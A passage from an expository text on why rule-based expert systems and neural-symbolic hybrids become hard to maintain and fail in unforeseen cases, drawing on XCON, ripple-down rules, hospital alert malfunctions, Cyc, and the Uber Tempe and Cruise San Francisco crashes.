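- `path_clear` and `on_ramp` → `slow`

On a ramp both rules match, and the engine picks `slow` because that rule has more conditions. Later a colleague wants the robot to set off only with a charged battery and a closed lid, and rewrites the first rule:

- `path_clear` and `battery_ok` and `lid_closed` → `go`

This rule now has three conditions, so it has priority on the ramp too, and the robot takes the ramp at full speed even though nobody edited the ramp rule. A checker that ignores the engine would report a conflict between `go` and `slow` both before and after the edit, so its report would not show that the robot's behaviour had changed.

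Other systems shared this trait with XCON. In MYCIN, the order of the conditions in a rule sometimes mattered, and some rules existed mainly to control when others ran. Preece and Shinghal found that a system at Bell Canada gave the right advice only because its rules were in a particular order.

Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"). Rule writers had to place each rule in a named step of a problem-solving method, such as proposing possible actions, discarding some of them, or carrying out the chosen one. Birmingham and Klinker (1993), in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, explain the general idea with Salt, a tool used to build a system for configuring elevators. The resulting program sets one part of the design at a time, checks it against the constraints, and revises earlier choices when a constraint fails.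 A programmer defines this order once, and the expert then supplies only ways of choosing values, constraints on them, and remedies for violations. An expert who adds a constraint on the cable therefore cannot accidentally change the order in which the program designs the rest of the elevator.

The robot's builders could similarly declare that `stop` takes priority over `slow`, and `slow` over `go`. The ramp rule would then stay in force when they add conditions to the rule for `go`. A solver could use the same priorities, so its results would match what the robot does.

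One fixed convention for choosing among matching rules may not suit every decision. Yen and colleagues give the example of a car that displays a warning when the tyre pressure or the brake fluid is low. If both are low, an engine that always picks a single rule shows the driver only one warning. Their system, CLASP, lets the builder declare for each kind of action whether the engine should apply one matching method or all of them.

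In 1987, Soloway and colleagues could not determine how much RIME helped, because Digital was still writing XCON's successor in the new language. They could judge its potential, but could not measure how much work it would take to change half of a finished system every year. The design also rested on partial knowledge. Bachant (1988) writes in *RIME* that XCON worked well every day, but that its developers' understanding of the task still seemed incomplete when they considered building a tool to acquire its knowledge.

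PROSE, a system in daily use, offers some evidence. Its product knowledge consists of descriptions with almost no control logic. One type of equipment shelf, for instance, has seven slots that line cards share with monitoring cards, so a single statement limits the line cards to seven minus the number of monitoring cards. The program uses the same knowledge to generate configurations and to check those that customers draw up. The language also rejects many contradictory descriptions before the program runs. The developers credit these checks with making the knowledge much easier to maintain, but give no figures for the effort before and after.

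### A concept added halfway

Explicit control would not have prevented another common fault, in which someone adds a concept to a rule base but does not carry it through. Preece and Shinghal found a clear case when they ran COVER on DISPLAN, which planned care for patients of the British health service. Three of its rules said, in effect:

1. If a patient is lucid, there is no problem with the patient's mental state.
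2. If a patient is lucid, the assessment of mental state is irrelevant.
3. If the assessment of any category is irrelevant, there is no problem with that category.

The first rule is redundant because the other two lead to the same conclusion. The builders had added the idea of an irrelevant assessment later and had not fully revised the rules to fit it. COVER found the redundancy by following the chain of rules.

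The leftover rule does no harm until someone changes the policy. Suppose the health service decides that lucid patients with a recent head injury need an assessment. A maintainer adds this exception to rule 2, which handles relevance. Rule 1 still concludes that such patients have no problem, so the new policy has no effect.

Another pair of DISPLAN's rules did conflict. If a patient was homeless, one rule concluded that the patient would not be going home, and the other marked every category in the home assessment as irrelevant. "Going home" was one of those categories, so the system could conclude both "no" and "irrelevant" for a question that allows only one answer. Whoever wrote the second, more general rule had probably not thought of this case.

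COVER's anomaly checks found faults in DISPLAN after its developers had tested it and delivered it to users, so such checks can find faults that remain after ordinary testing. Preece and Shinghal recommend them particularly for maintenance and expansion. But a check can find a half-finished change only if the old and new rules use the same names for the same things.

### Experts give reasons that fit the occasion

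Some rule bases needed constant revision even though their subject changed little. GARVAN-ES1, one of the first medical expert systems in routine use, added comments to laboratory reports on patients' blood chemistry to help family doctors interpret them. Its staff maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, trace maintenance problems to how experts explain their decisions. When asked for an explanation, experts justify the decision and never report how they reached it. The justification depends on the situation. It is accurate and sufficient there, but problems start when an engineer turns it into a general rule.

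Suppose a zoologist is asked why an animal is a frog and not a leopard, and answers, "It croaks." An engineer writes this down as the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog", which works until someone applies it to a toad. The zoologist's answer was still correct, because it only had to distinguish a frog from a leopard.

If this is right, no amount of interviewing will produce a finished rule base. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites a project by Compton and others that always needed one more essential change, and concludes that a rule base may never stop changing, even in a stable field. Checks for missing rules would also be limited. The rule about frogs, for example, already gives an answer for toads, so a check would find no gap there.

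### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen drew a practical conclusion and designed a method called ripple-down rules, in which experts correct the system case by case while it is in use. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, illustrates it with animals. In the simplest version, it works as follows:

1. The rule base starts with a default, such as "no conclusion".
2. When a case arrives, the engine starts at the default and moves to more specific rules. The last rule that applies gives the answer.
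3. An expert looks at the answer. If it is wrong, the expert enters the right one.
4. The system compares the new case with the stored case behind the rule that gave the wrong answer. The expert picks at least one feature in which they differ.
5. The system adds a new rule with that feature as an exception to the rule that failed, and leaves the old rule as it was.
6. It stores the new case with the new rule and checks that all the stored cases still get the right answers.

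The stored cases are called cornerstone cases. Suppose the rule base classifies anything that croaks as a frog, and the cornerstone case for that rule is a frog that breeds in water. The next case is a toad that croaks, breeds in water, and has short back legs and black spots. The expert can use either the legs or the spots to distinguish it from the frog. If the expert picks the legs, the new rule reads "except that if the back legs are short, it is a toad", and it applies only to animals that croak. If the expert picks the spots, the system will later classify a spotted frog as a toad, and the expert will have to add another exception.

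Experts have used ripple-down rules on a large scale. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes a pathology laboratory where experts added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while the system interpreted 6,000,000 cases, or about one new rule for every 375 cases. A follow-up, *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), analysed several years of logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells such systems. Experts kept adding rules for years, and they could add one quickly however large or old the rule base was.

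In XCON, by contrast, changes became harder as the rules accumulated. The tasks differ, though, because commenting on a blood test means classifying one case, while XCON had to fit many components together. The number of rules added also doesn't show how many of the comments were right.

The method has several drawbacks. In its purer versions, experts never delete or change a rule, so redundancy builds up. In Richards's example, five rules are enough to name five animals. If the expert later wants the system to state the type of animal as well, such as mammal or amphibian, the simplest version needs ten rules, and a version that allows several conclusions per case needs eight. The resulting rules also depend on the order in which cases arrive. If the toad had come before the leopard, the second version would have needed one rule fewer.

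The more serious limit for safety is that experts correct only the errors they notice. The laboratory's system interpreted almost 7,000 cases a day, and the recheck in step 6 covers only stored cases, so a new exception can introduce an error in a case that was never stored. A solver could help, because each path through the exceptions can be written as an ordinary rule, such as "if it does not croak, has black spots and is black, it is a panther". The solver could then check whether any possible input leads to a forbidden conclusion, as it does for any other rule base.

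### Hospital alerts that stopped working

Hospitals still rely on thousands of if-then rules, many of which warn doctors about missing tests or unsuitable drugs. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures of such alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016). The study did not test the checks, so the last column of the table is inferred from how they work.

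| What changed | What went wrong | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Another system's internal code for the heart drug amiodarone | A reminder to monitor the thyroid of patients on the drug stopped appearing | Checking that every condition in a rule still has a source |
| The rule itself, through an accidental edit | A reminder to test children for lead stopped appearing | Comparing the old and new versions with a solver |
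| The electronic record software, through an upgrade | Many alerts appeared without reason | Rerunning stored cases on the upgraded software |
| An outside service that classifies drugs, through a malfunction | An alert suggested drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one | Testing the facts that the service supplied |

Only one of the four failures began with a change to a rule. The amiodarone rule was still correct, but the symbol in it no longer matched anything in the hospital's data. A program like COVER would have found this only if someone had given it the other system's current list of codes, and the person who changed the code may not have known the rule existed.

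The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee such systems. Of those who replied, 93 percent had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The survey was small, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer it.

In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Adam Wright and others collected 68 cases from 14 sites. The most common causes were errors in building a rule, errors in working out what it should do, and the introduction of new concepts or terms. The last cause resembles what happened in DISPLAN. Hospitals most often learned of a fault from a user's report. Users notice an alert that appears for the wrong patient much more easily than one that fails to appear, so missing alerts are probably more common than the reports suggest.

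### When the network changes and the rules do not

In a hybrid, the network is the other system. Retraining it is like changing the drug code, except that the symbol keeps its name. After retraining, the robot's network still outputs `person_ahead`, but for a different set of images. The consequences described here are inferences from the older cases and from results on how networks learn.

A network that makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces can still make new ones. Suppose the old network missed the person in 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one misses 60. Of those 60, 40 may be images that the old network got right, for example of people in wheelchairs. Any rules the builders added to compensate for the old network's weaknesses will not cover these new mistakes.

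Rules that correct a network can also become dangerous because the network has improved. In a hypothetical example, a life-size poster of a person hangs at the end of a corridor. The network reports `person_ahead` every time, and the robot halts. The builders add an exception, "at the poster, ignore `person_ahead` and go". The solver rejects it because a constraint forbids combining `person_ahead` with `go`, so the builders exempt that spot from the constraint. The exception is risky from the start, but nearly every report of a person there is false. Then the builders retrain the network, and it learns to tell posters from people. Now nearly every report at that spot is of a real person, and the exception still sends the robot forward.

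Rerunning the cornerstone case would not expose this. The builders stored the image of the poster with `go` as the right answer. The new network outputs `path_clear` for that image and the robot goes, so the test passes. But the exception no longer fires on the case that prompted it. A program could check whether it still fires after every retraining, but would need the stored image. Ripple-down rules store a case as a list of features, and in a hybrid those features came from the old network, so a test on them would miss the change.

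Retraining can even reverse what a symbol means. In the exclusive-or experiment by van Krieken and colleagues, 11 of 20 runs swapped the two digits. If the other nine learned the intended reading, about half of all pairs of runs would disagree about the digits. If a builder replaced one network with another that read the digits the opposite way, accuracy on the final answers would stay the same, but any other rule that used the digits would start giving wrong answers.

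Deliberately redefining a label causes a similar problem. Suppose the builders decide to stop counting cyclists as people. If they add an output called `cyclist_ahead` and forget to write a rule for it, the old check for unused inputs will report it. But if they only change the instructions for labeling the training images, the symbols and rules stay the same. No check on the rules will report anything, even though the proof that the robot stops for `person_ahead` no longer covers cyclists.

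The effect of replacing a language model depends on its job. If it wrote the rules before the system went into service, the existing rules stay as they are. If it translates each user's text into facts, the new model is in effect a new network. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. Both versions are long out of date, but a better model can break a fixed interface as easily as a worse one.

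A change in how the model interprets a text is harder to notice than a failure of that kind, which stops the program from running. Suppose an employee asks about parental leave and mentions having started "in the spring". The old model left the length of service unknown, so the system prompted the employee for a date. The new model outputs a guess of eight months, and the rules give a definite answer based on it.

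### Which proofs and tests have to be rerun?

If the builders have split the safety property into contracts, a change need not invalidate all the earlier verification. The table applies this reasoning to common changes. "Contract" here means what the network or language model guarantees to the rules.

| Change | Checks on the rules | Evidence for the contract | Proof that the contract keeps the system safe | Stored cases |
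|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a rule | rerun | still valid | rerun | rerun |
| Retrained network, same labels | valid if the new outputs respect the declared constraints | collect again | valid if the contract is unchanged | rerun from the original images |
| Redefined label | review the constraints, then rerun | collect again with new labels | review what the property now means | relabel, then rerun |
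| New language model translates the text | valid if the new outputs respect the declared constraints | collect again | valid if the contract is unchanged | rerun from the original texts |
| Upgraded inference engine | valid if the engine still behaves as assumed | still valid | recheck the assumptions about the engine | rerun |

The proof about the whole system still holds after retraining only if the new network fully meets the old contract. In the crosswind example, suppose a retrained network can guarantee only 1.3 instead of 1.25. The bound on the car's distance from the centre then rises from 3 to 3.05 and the proof fails, although the difference might never show up on a test drive.

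Builders also have to know which versions of a system's parts belong together. Before PROSE, AT&T's product information was spread over engineering drawings, ordering guides and spreadsheets, which became inconsistent as people updated some and forgot others. A hybrid has at least a rule base, a trained network, labelling instructions and test cases, which can become inconsistent in the same way. Vehicle's fingerprint check can detect a replaced network file, but not a change to the labelling instructions.

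The tests also need maintenance. Menzies calls this the recursive maintenance problem. If people use one body of knowledge to maintain another, they have to maintain the first as well, and he found that most research ignored this. In a hybrid, if a test image's label follows an old definition, the test will mark a correct answer as wrong or a wrong answer as correct.

A solver can recheck a small rule base in less than a second, so builders can rerun those checks after every change. Evidence about the network takes much longer to collect. The robot's builders needed 3,000 encounters without a failure to support the network's contract, which takes a month at 100 encounters a day. If they retrain the network every month, they replace each version just as they finish collecting the evidence for it. They can save time by replaying recorded encounters through the new network, but only if they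 have kept those recordings out of its training data.

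## How do systems fail in cases their builders did not foresee?

Expert systems often gave wrong answers in cases their builders did not foresee, with no sign that anything was unusual. Critics called them brittle because they performed well on the cases their rules described but made confident errors just outside them. Builders tried two remedies. One was to give programs a vast stock of common sense, which took decades and disappointed most observers. The other was to make programs warn about unusual cases, which worked fairly well in tests. Neural networks handle far more variety than hand-written rules, but they too can be wrong without warning. Two well-documented crashes of self-driving cars show how such errors combine with gaps in the rest of the design.

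### What MYCIN's rules left out

McCarthy (1984) reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that MYCIN scored better at its intended task than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as experts on bacterial diseases. He still called almost all expert systems brittle, because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no sign that they had reached their limits.

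In John McCarthy's example, a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had concepts for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but none for illness or death, so its builders had no way to write a rule about keeping the patient alive in the meantime.

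MYCIN rejected words outside its vocabulary. The program was finished before scientists understood the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease, so a doctor who entered the bacteria's name got the reply "unrecognized response". That reply was unhelpful but safe, whereas the cholera advice was more dangerous because MYCIN recognised every word the doctor typed.

Systems like MYCIN were brittle partly because their vocabularies were small, but a deeper cause was that their knowledge was shallow. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that such knowledge bases often did not state the limits of what they contained. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases in a few steps, with no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment works. Human experts also take shortcuts in common cases, but they go back to fundamentals in difficult and unusual ones, which MYCIN could not do.

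Builders could extend a system's scope by hand, but this took a lot of work. Bobrow and colleagues report that developers added about 2,500 rules to XCON after its first prototype. About half of these covered cases that the original rules were not meant to handle, with about 35 percent dealing with new types of computer and another 15 percent extending the task itself, for example to laying out cables. In a retrospective on the field, Senator (2026, *Implications for AI Research*) lists brittleness, high costs and the inability to learn among the reasons people came to regard expert systems as a failed technology.

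### Why a search for missing rules does not help

COVER's search for missing rules could not find cases that depended on something absent from the rules. The delivery robot has the same problem. Its repaired rules give a command for every allowed combination of `person_ahead` and `path_clear`. But if the robot reaches the top of a staircase with no person ahead and nothing blocking the way, the network outputs `path_clear` and the robot drives down the stairs.

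Whether this is a network error or a gap in the rules depends on what the builders meant by `path_clear`. If they defined it in their labelling instructions as "no obstacle within 2 metres", the network was right and the rules lack a concept for the floor. If they defined it as "safe to drive", the network was wrong. Builders who never thought of stairs probably didn't decide which they meant.

A complete set of rules may not be worth having, even within the existing vocabulary. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, consider completeness checks of little use in practice, because most of the combinations they cover may never occur. One of their data sets has 21,822 thyroid tests, each with 32 attributes. Even if every attribute had only two possible values, there would be about 4.3 billion combinations, and the data set could contain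 at most about one in 197,000 of them. Experts could judge the rest, but their answers tend to become speculative for cases outside their experience.

### Writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, started the Cyc project in 1984 to give programs the everyday knowledge they lacked. He liked to tell how a 1980s program had diagnosed his car with measles, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). Cyc's staff wrote down facts too obvious for any textbook. They recorded, for example, that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). Expert systems built on Cyc would then be able to use this knowledge when their own rules did not cover a case.

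Lenat expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would start to learn by reading and running its own experiments. Liu (2025), in an essay based on archival research, concludes that this never happened and that the project failed. By then Cyc contained about 30 million assertions and had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

Other assessments of Cyc are less harsh but still unenthusiastic. An earlier Stanford Magazine article reports that Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, questioned Cyc briefly in 1994 and found its knowledge and reasoning weaker than advertised. Cyc did find commercial uses, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed that they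 had once sat next to each other. This is a good example of common sense filling a gap in specialist rules. But the company behind Cyc still had to interview experts and enter their knowledge for each new application.

Common sense also makes a rule base harder to verify. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, note that almost everything people know is true only by default. Even the rule that every person has an older biological mother must have exceptions, or there would already have been infinitely many people. The classic checks assumed that new facts never overturn a conclusion, and defaults violate that assumption. Inference is also far too slow in a logic that can express anything one can say in English, although Lenat and Marcus say Cyc has ways around this.

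By Garrido-Merchán and Puente's price estimates, an assertion in Cyc cost roughly 15,000 times as much as one from a language model, though Cyc's staff wrote theirs by hand. But a larger store of facts would not help the robot on the stairs. Even if its rule base contained the fact that wheeled robots fall down stairs, the engine would never use it, because the network has no output for stairs.

### Programs that warn about unusual cases

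The other remedy leaves the gaps in place and tries to detect when a case falls into one. Compton and colleagues built such warnings into ripple-down rules, the method in which experts correct a system case by case. They called the behaviour "prudence". For each path through the rules, the program records which values of each attribute it has seen, or the range if the attribute is a number. It then handles a new case as follows:

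1. The program follows the rules to a conclusion.
2. It compares every attribute with the record for that path, including attributes that no rule mentions.
3. If any value is new, it asks an expert to check the conclusion.
4. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the program adds the new value to the record. If not, the expert adds a rule, which starts a record of its own.

To test this on thousands of cases, they replaced the human expert with a simulated one, a second rule base that a learning algorithm had derived from the same data. The system started with no rules and learned from the simulated expert's corrections. The table gives the results when the simulated expert corrected every error, whether or not the system had warned about it.

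| Data | Cases | Share of errors without a warning | Undetected errors as a share of all cases | Cases with an unnecessary warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests | 21,822 | 8% | 0.2% | about 15% |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 19% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe endgames | 958 | 28% | 1.5% | 14% |

In practice, an expert who relies on the warnings will correct only the errors they reveal. When Compton and colleagues simulated this with the thyroid tests, the share of errors without a warning rose to 14 percent. These errors made up 0.4 percent of all cases, which is still a strong result for a system that began with no rules. In an earlier trial, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system. The program warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases.

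Compton and colleagues examined the 47 thyroid errors that the program missed in the first test. In nearly all of them, several results were slightly abnormal, but each was within the range already seen and only the combination was unusual. The program could record pairs of values instead, but 32 attributes form 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three, and each combination it records is another source of false alarms.

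This method would probably have warned about MYCIN's cholera advice the first time, because no earlier patient on that path would have had cholera. But a doctor who checked only whether tetracycline kills the bacteria might have accepted the advice. The method would then have added cholera to its list of familiar values and given no warning for the next cholera patient on that path.

The program's results also depend on what it records. When Compton and colleagues kept one record per conclusion instead of one per path, the program missed 52 percent of the thyroid errors. Different paths can lead to the same conclusion, so a value that is very unusual on one path may be ordinary on another. Compton and colleagues therefore doubted that the method would help conventional expert systems, where many rules can lead to the same intermediate conclusion.

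### What changes with a neural network

One source of brittleness was that nobody could list in advance all the forms an input might take. Neural networks removed it. Belle and Marcus give the example of black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. There are 2²⁵⁶ such images, or about 10⁷⁷, too many to write a rule for each. A network trained on examples can classify most of the ordinary ones, including many it has never processed.

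An ordinary neural network computes an output for every image, even one that looks like nothing in its training data, and it can assign that output a high probability. It has no equivalent of "unrecognized response". Belle and Marcus write that networks have no built-in way to handle settings that differ from those where their data was collected. Retraining can help but is often expensive, and they see no general solution. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus included an accurate record of what a system does and does not know among their requirements for trustworthy AI.

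Applying Compton and colleagues' method to a hybrid's symbols would achieve little. The delivery robot's rules receive only two yes-or-no facts, and most of the four possible combinations would be familiar after a few days in a corridor. Those facts do not record what was strange about an image, so a useful detector has to examine the image itself, the network's internal representation of it, or data from another sensor.

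Comparing several networks, as bears does, helps only with facts that the training data left ambiguous. If every network has learned that an empty stretch of corridor means `path_clear`, they may all output `path_clear` at the top of the stairs, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

False alarms are also a bigger problem in a robot than in a laboratory. A system that gives unnecessary warnings on 15 percent of cases still saves a lot of work for a pathologist who would otherwise check every report. The robot processes 36,000 images an hour, so the same rate would give it 5,400 false alarms in that time. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would give 36, and the builders would be tempted to add a short delay before the robot reacts to an alarm, like the one Uber's engineers built into a car.

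### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

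| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
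| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's way |

The sensors detected the woman crossing the road in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. This error might have been harmless if the software had not also been designed to discard the record of an object's earlier movements whenever its classification changed. Although she was walking steadily, the software therefore treated her as a new, stationary object several times. When a classification lasted long enough for a new track, the software assigned her the typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle, which was to travel along the lane.

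The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking. The software could still use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The speeds in the NTSB's data imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's limits on braking. The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the crash, when only about 22 metres were left and the car could no longer stop within those limits.

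A built-in pause then used up most of the remaining time. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and in that situation the software was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

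None of the four anomaly checks would have flagged these rules, since the rules don't contradict each other and they provide a response for every case. A written contract between the classifier and the path predictor might have exposed the fault. It would have had to state how long a classification must stay the same for the prediction to work, and Uber could then have tested whether the classifier met that condition.

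The NTSB described how the car detected objects, predicted their paths and braked, but not which parts Uber had trained and which its engineers had written by hand. The one-second pause and the braking limits look like explicit settings. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

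### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in the next lane. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then dragged her about 6 metres as it pulled over with her trapped underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one on the technical causes. He advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

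The engineering firm Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In Koopman's timeline, however, the taxi stopped tracking the pedestrian reliably two seconds before hitting her and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. After the impact, a side camera showed her legs, which the software briefly detected but did not classify.

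The software then made two further errors. It classified the frontal collision as a side impact and failed to identify that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The design also omitted cases that a human driver would have considered. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. When it lost track of her, it did not infer that someone hit by a car a few feet away must still be nearby. That people do not vanish when they go out of sight is the sort of fact Lenat's staff entered in Cyc, and it would have been relevant. Cruise's staff described tracking her through such an impact as unrealistic and used the phrase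 "insane hypothetical".

The taxi pulled over because its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. After a frontal collision, it would have stayed where it was. It began to move about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited for a remote operator.

Two simpler mechanisms limited the harm. Shortly before the impact, the taxi braked because an unidentified object was in the road ahead, and the software treated any such object as a possible person. Later it stopped because a wheel was slipping; otherwise it might have dragged the woman for up to 30 metres. Neither mechanism depended on identifying what was there, so both still worked after the classification had failed.

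A little more is public about the learned parts than in Uber's case. A learned model predicted that the woman would be out of the taxi's lane in time, and the taxi more than doubled its speed while she crossed in front of it. Koopman does not say whether engineers wrote or trained the part that classified the collision. The technical report found no hardware or software failures, which suggests the harm came from the limits of the design.

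### The person who was supposed to notice

McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. A doctor who read the cholera advice would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too, and would have time to look up how to treat it. Bobrow and colleagues describe Pride, a Xerox system that helped engineers design the paper transports in copiers. Its builders assumed that some of the necessary knowledge would always be missing, and they planned for the user to contribute. When Pride's own advice failed to produce an acceptable design, it prompted the engineer for guidance.

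Uber relied on its operator in the same way, but she had been looking at her phone, and she had about a second to react after the pause began, during which no alarm sounded. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

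Cruise had removed the person from the car. Koopman considers this premature, because someone on board could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the collision and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.
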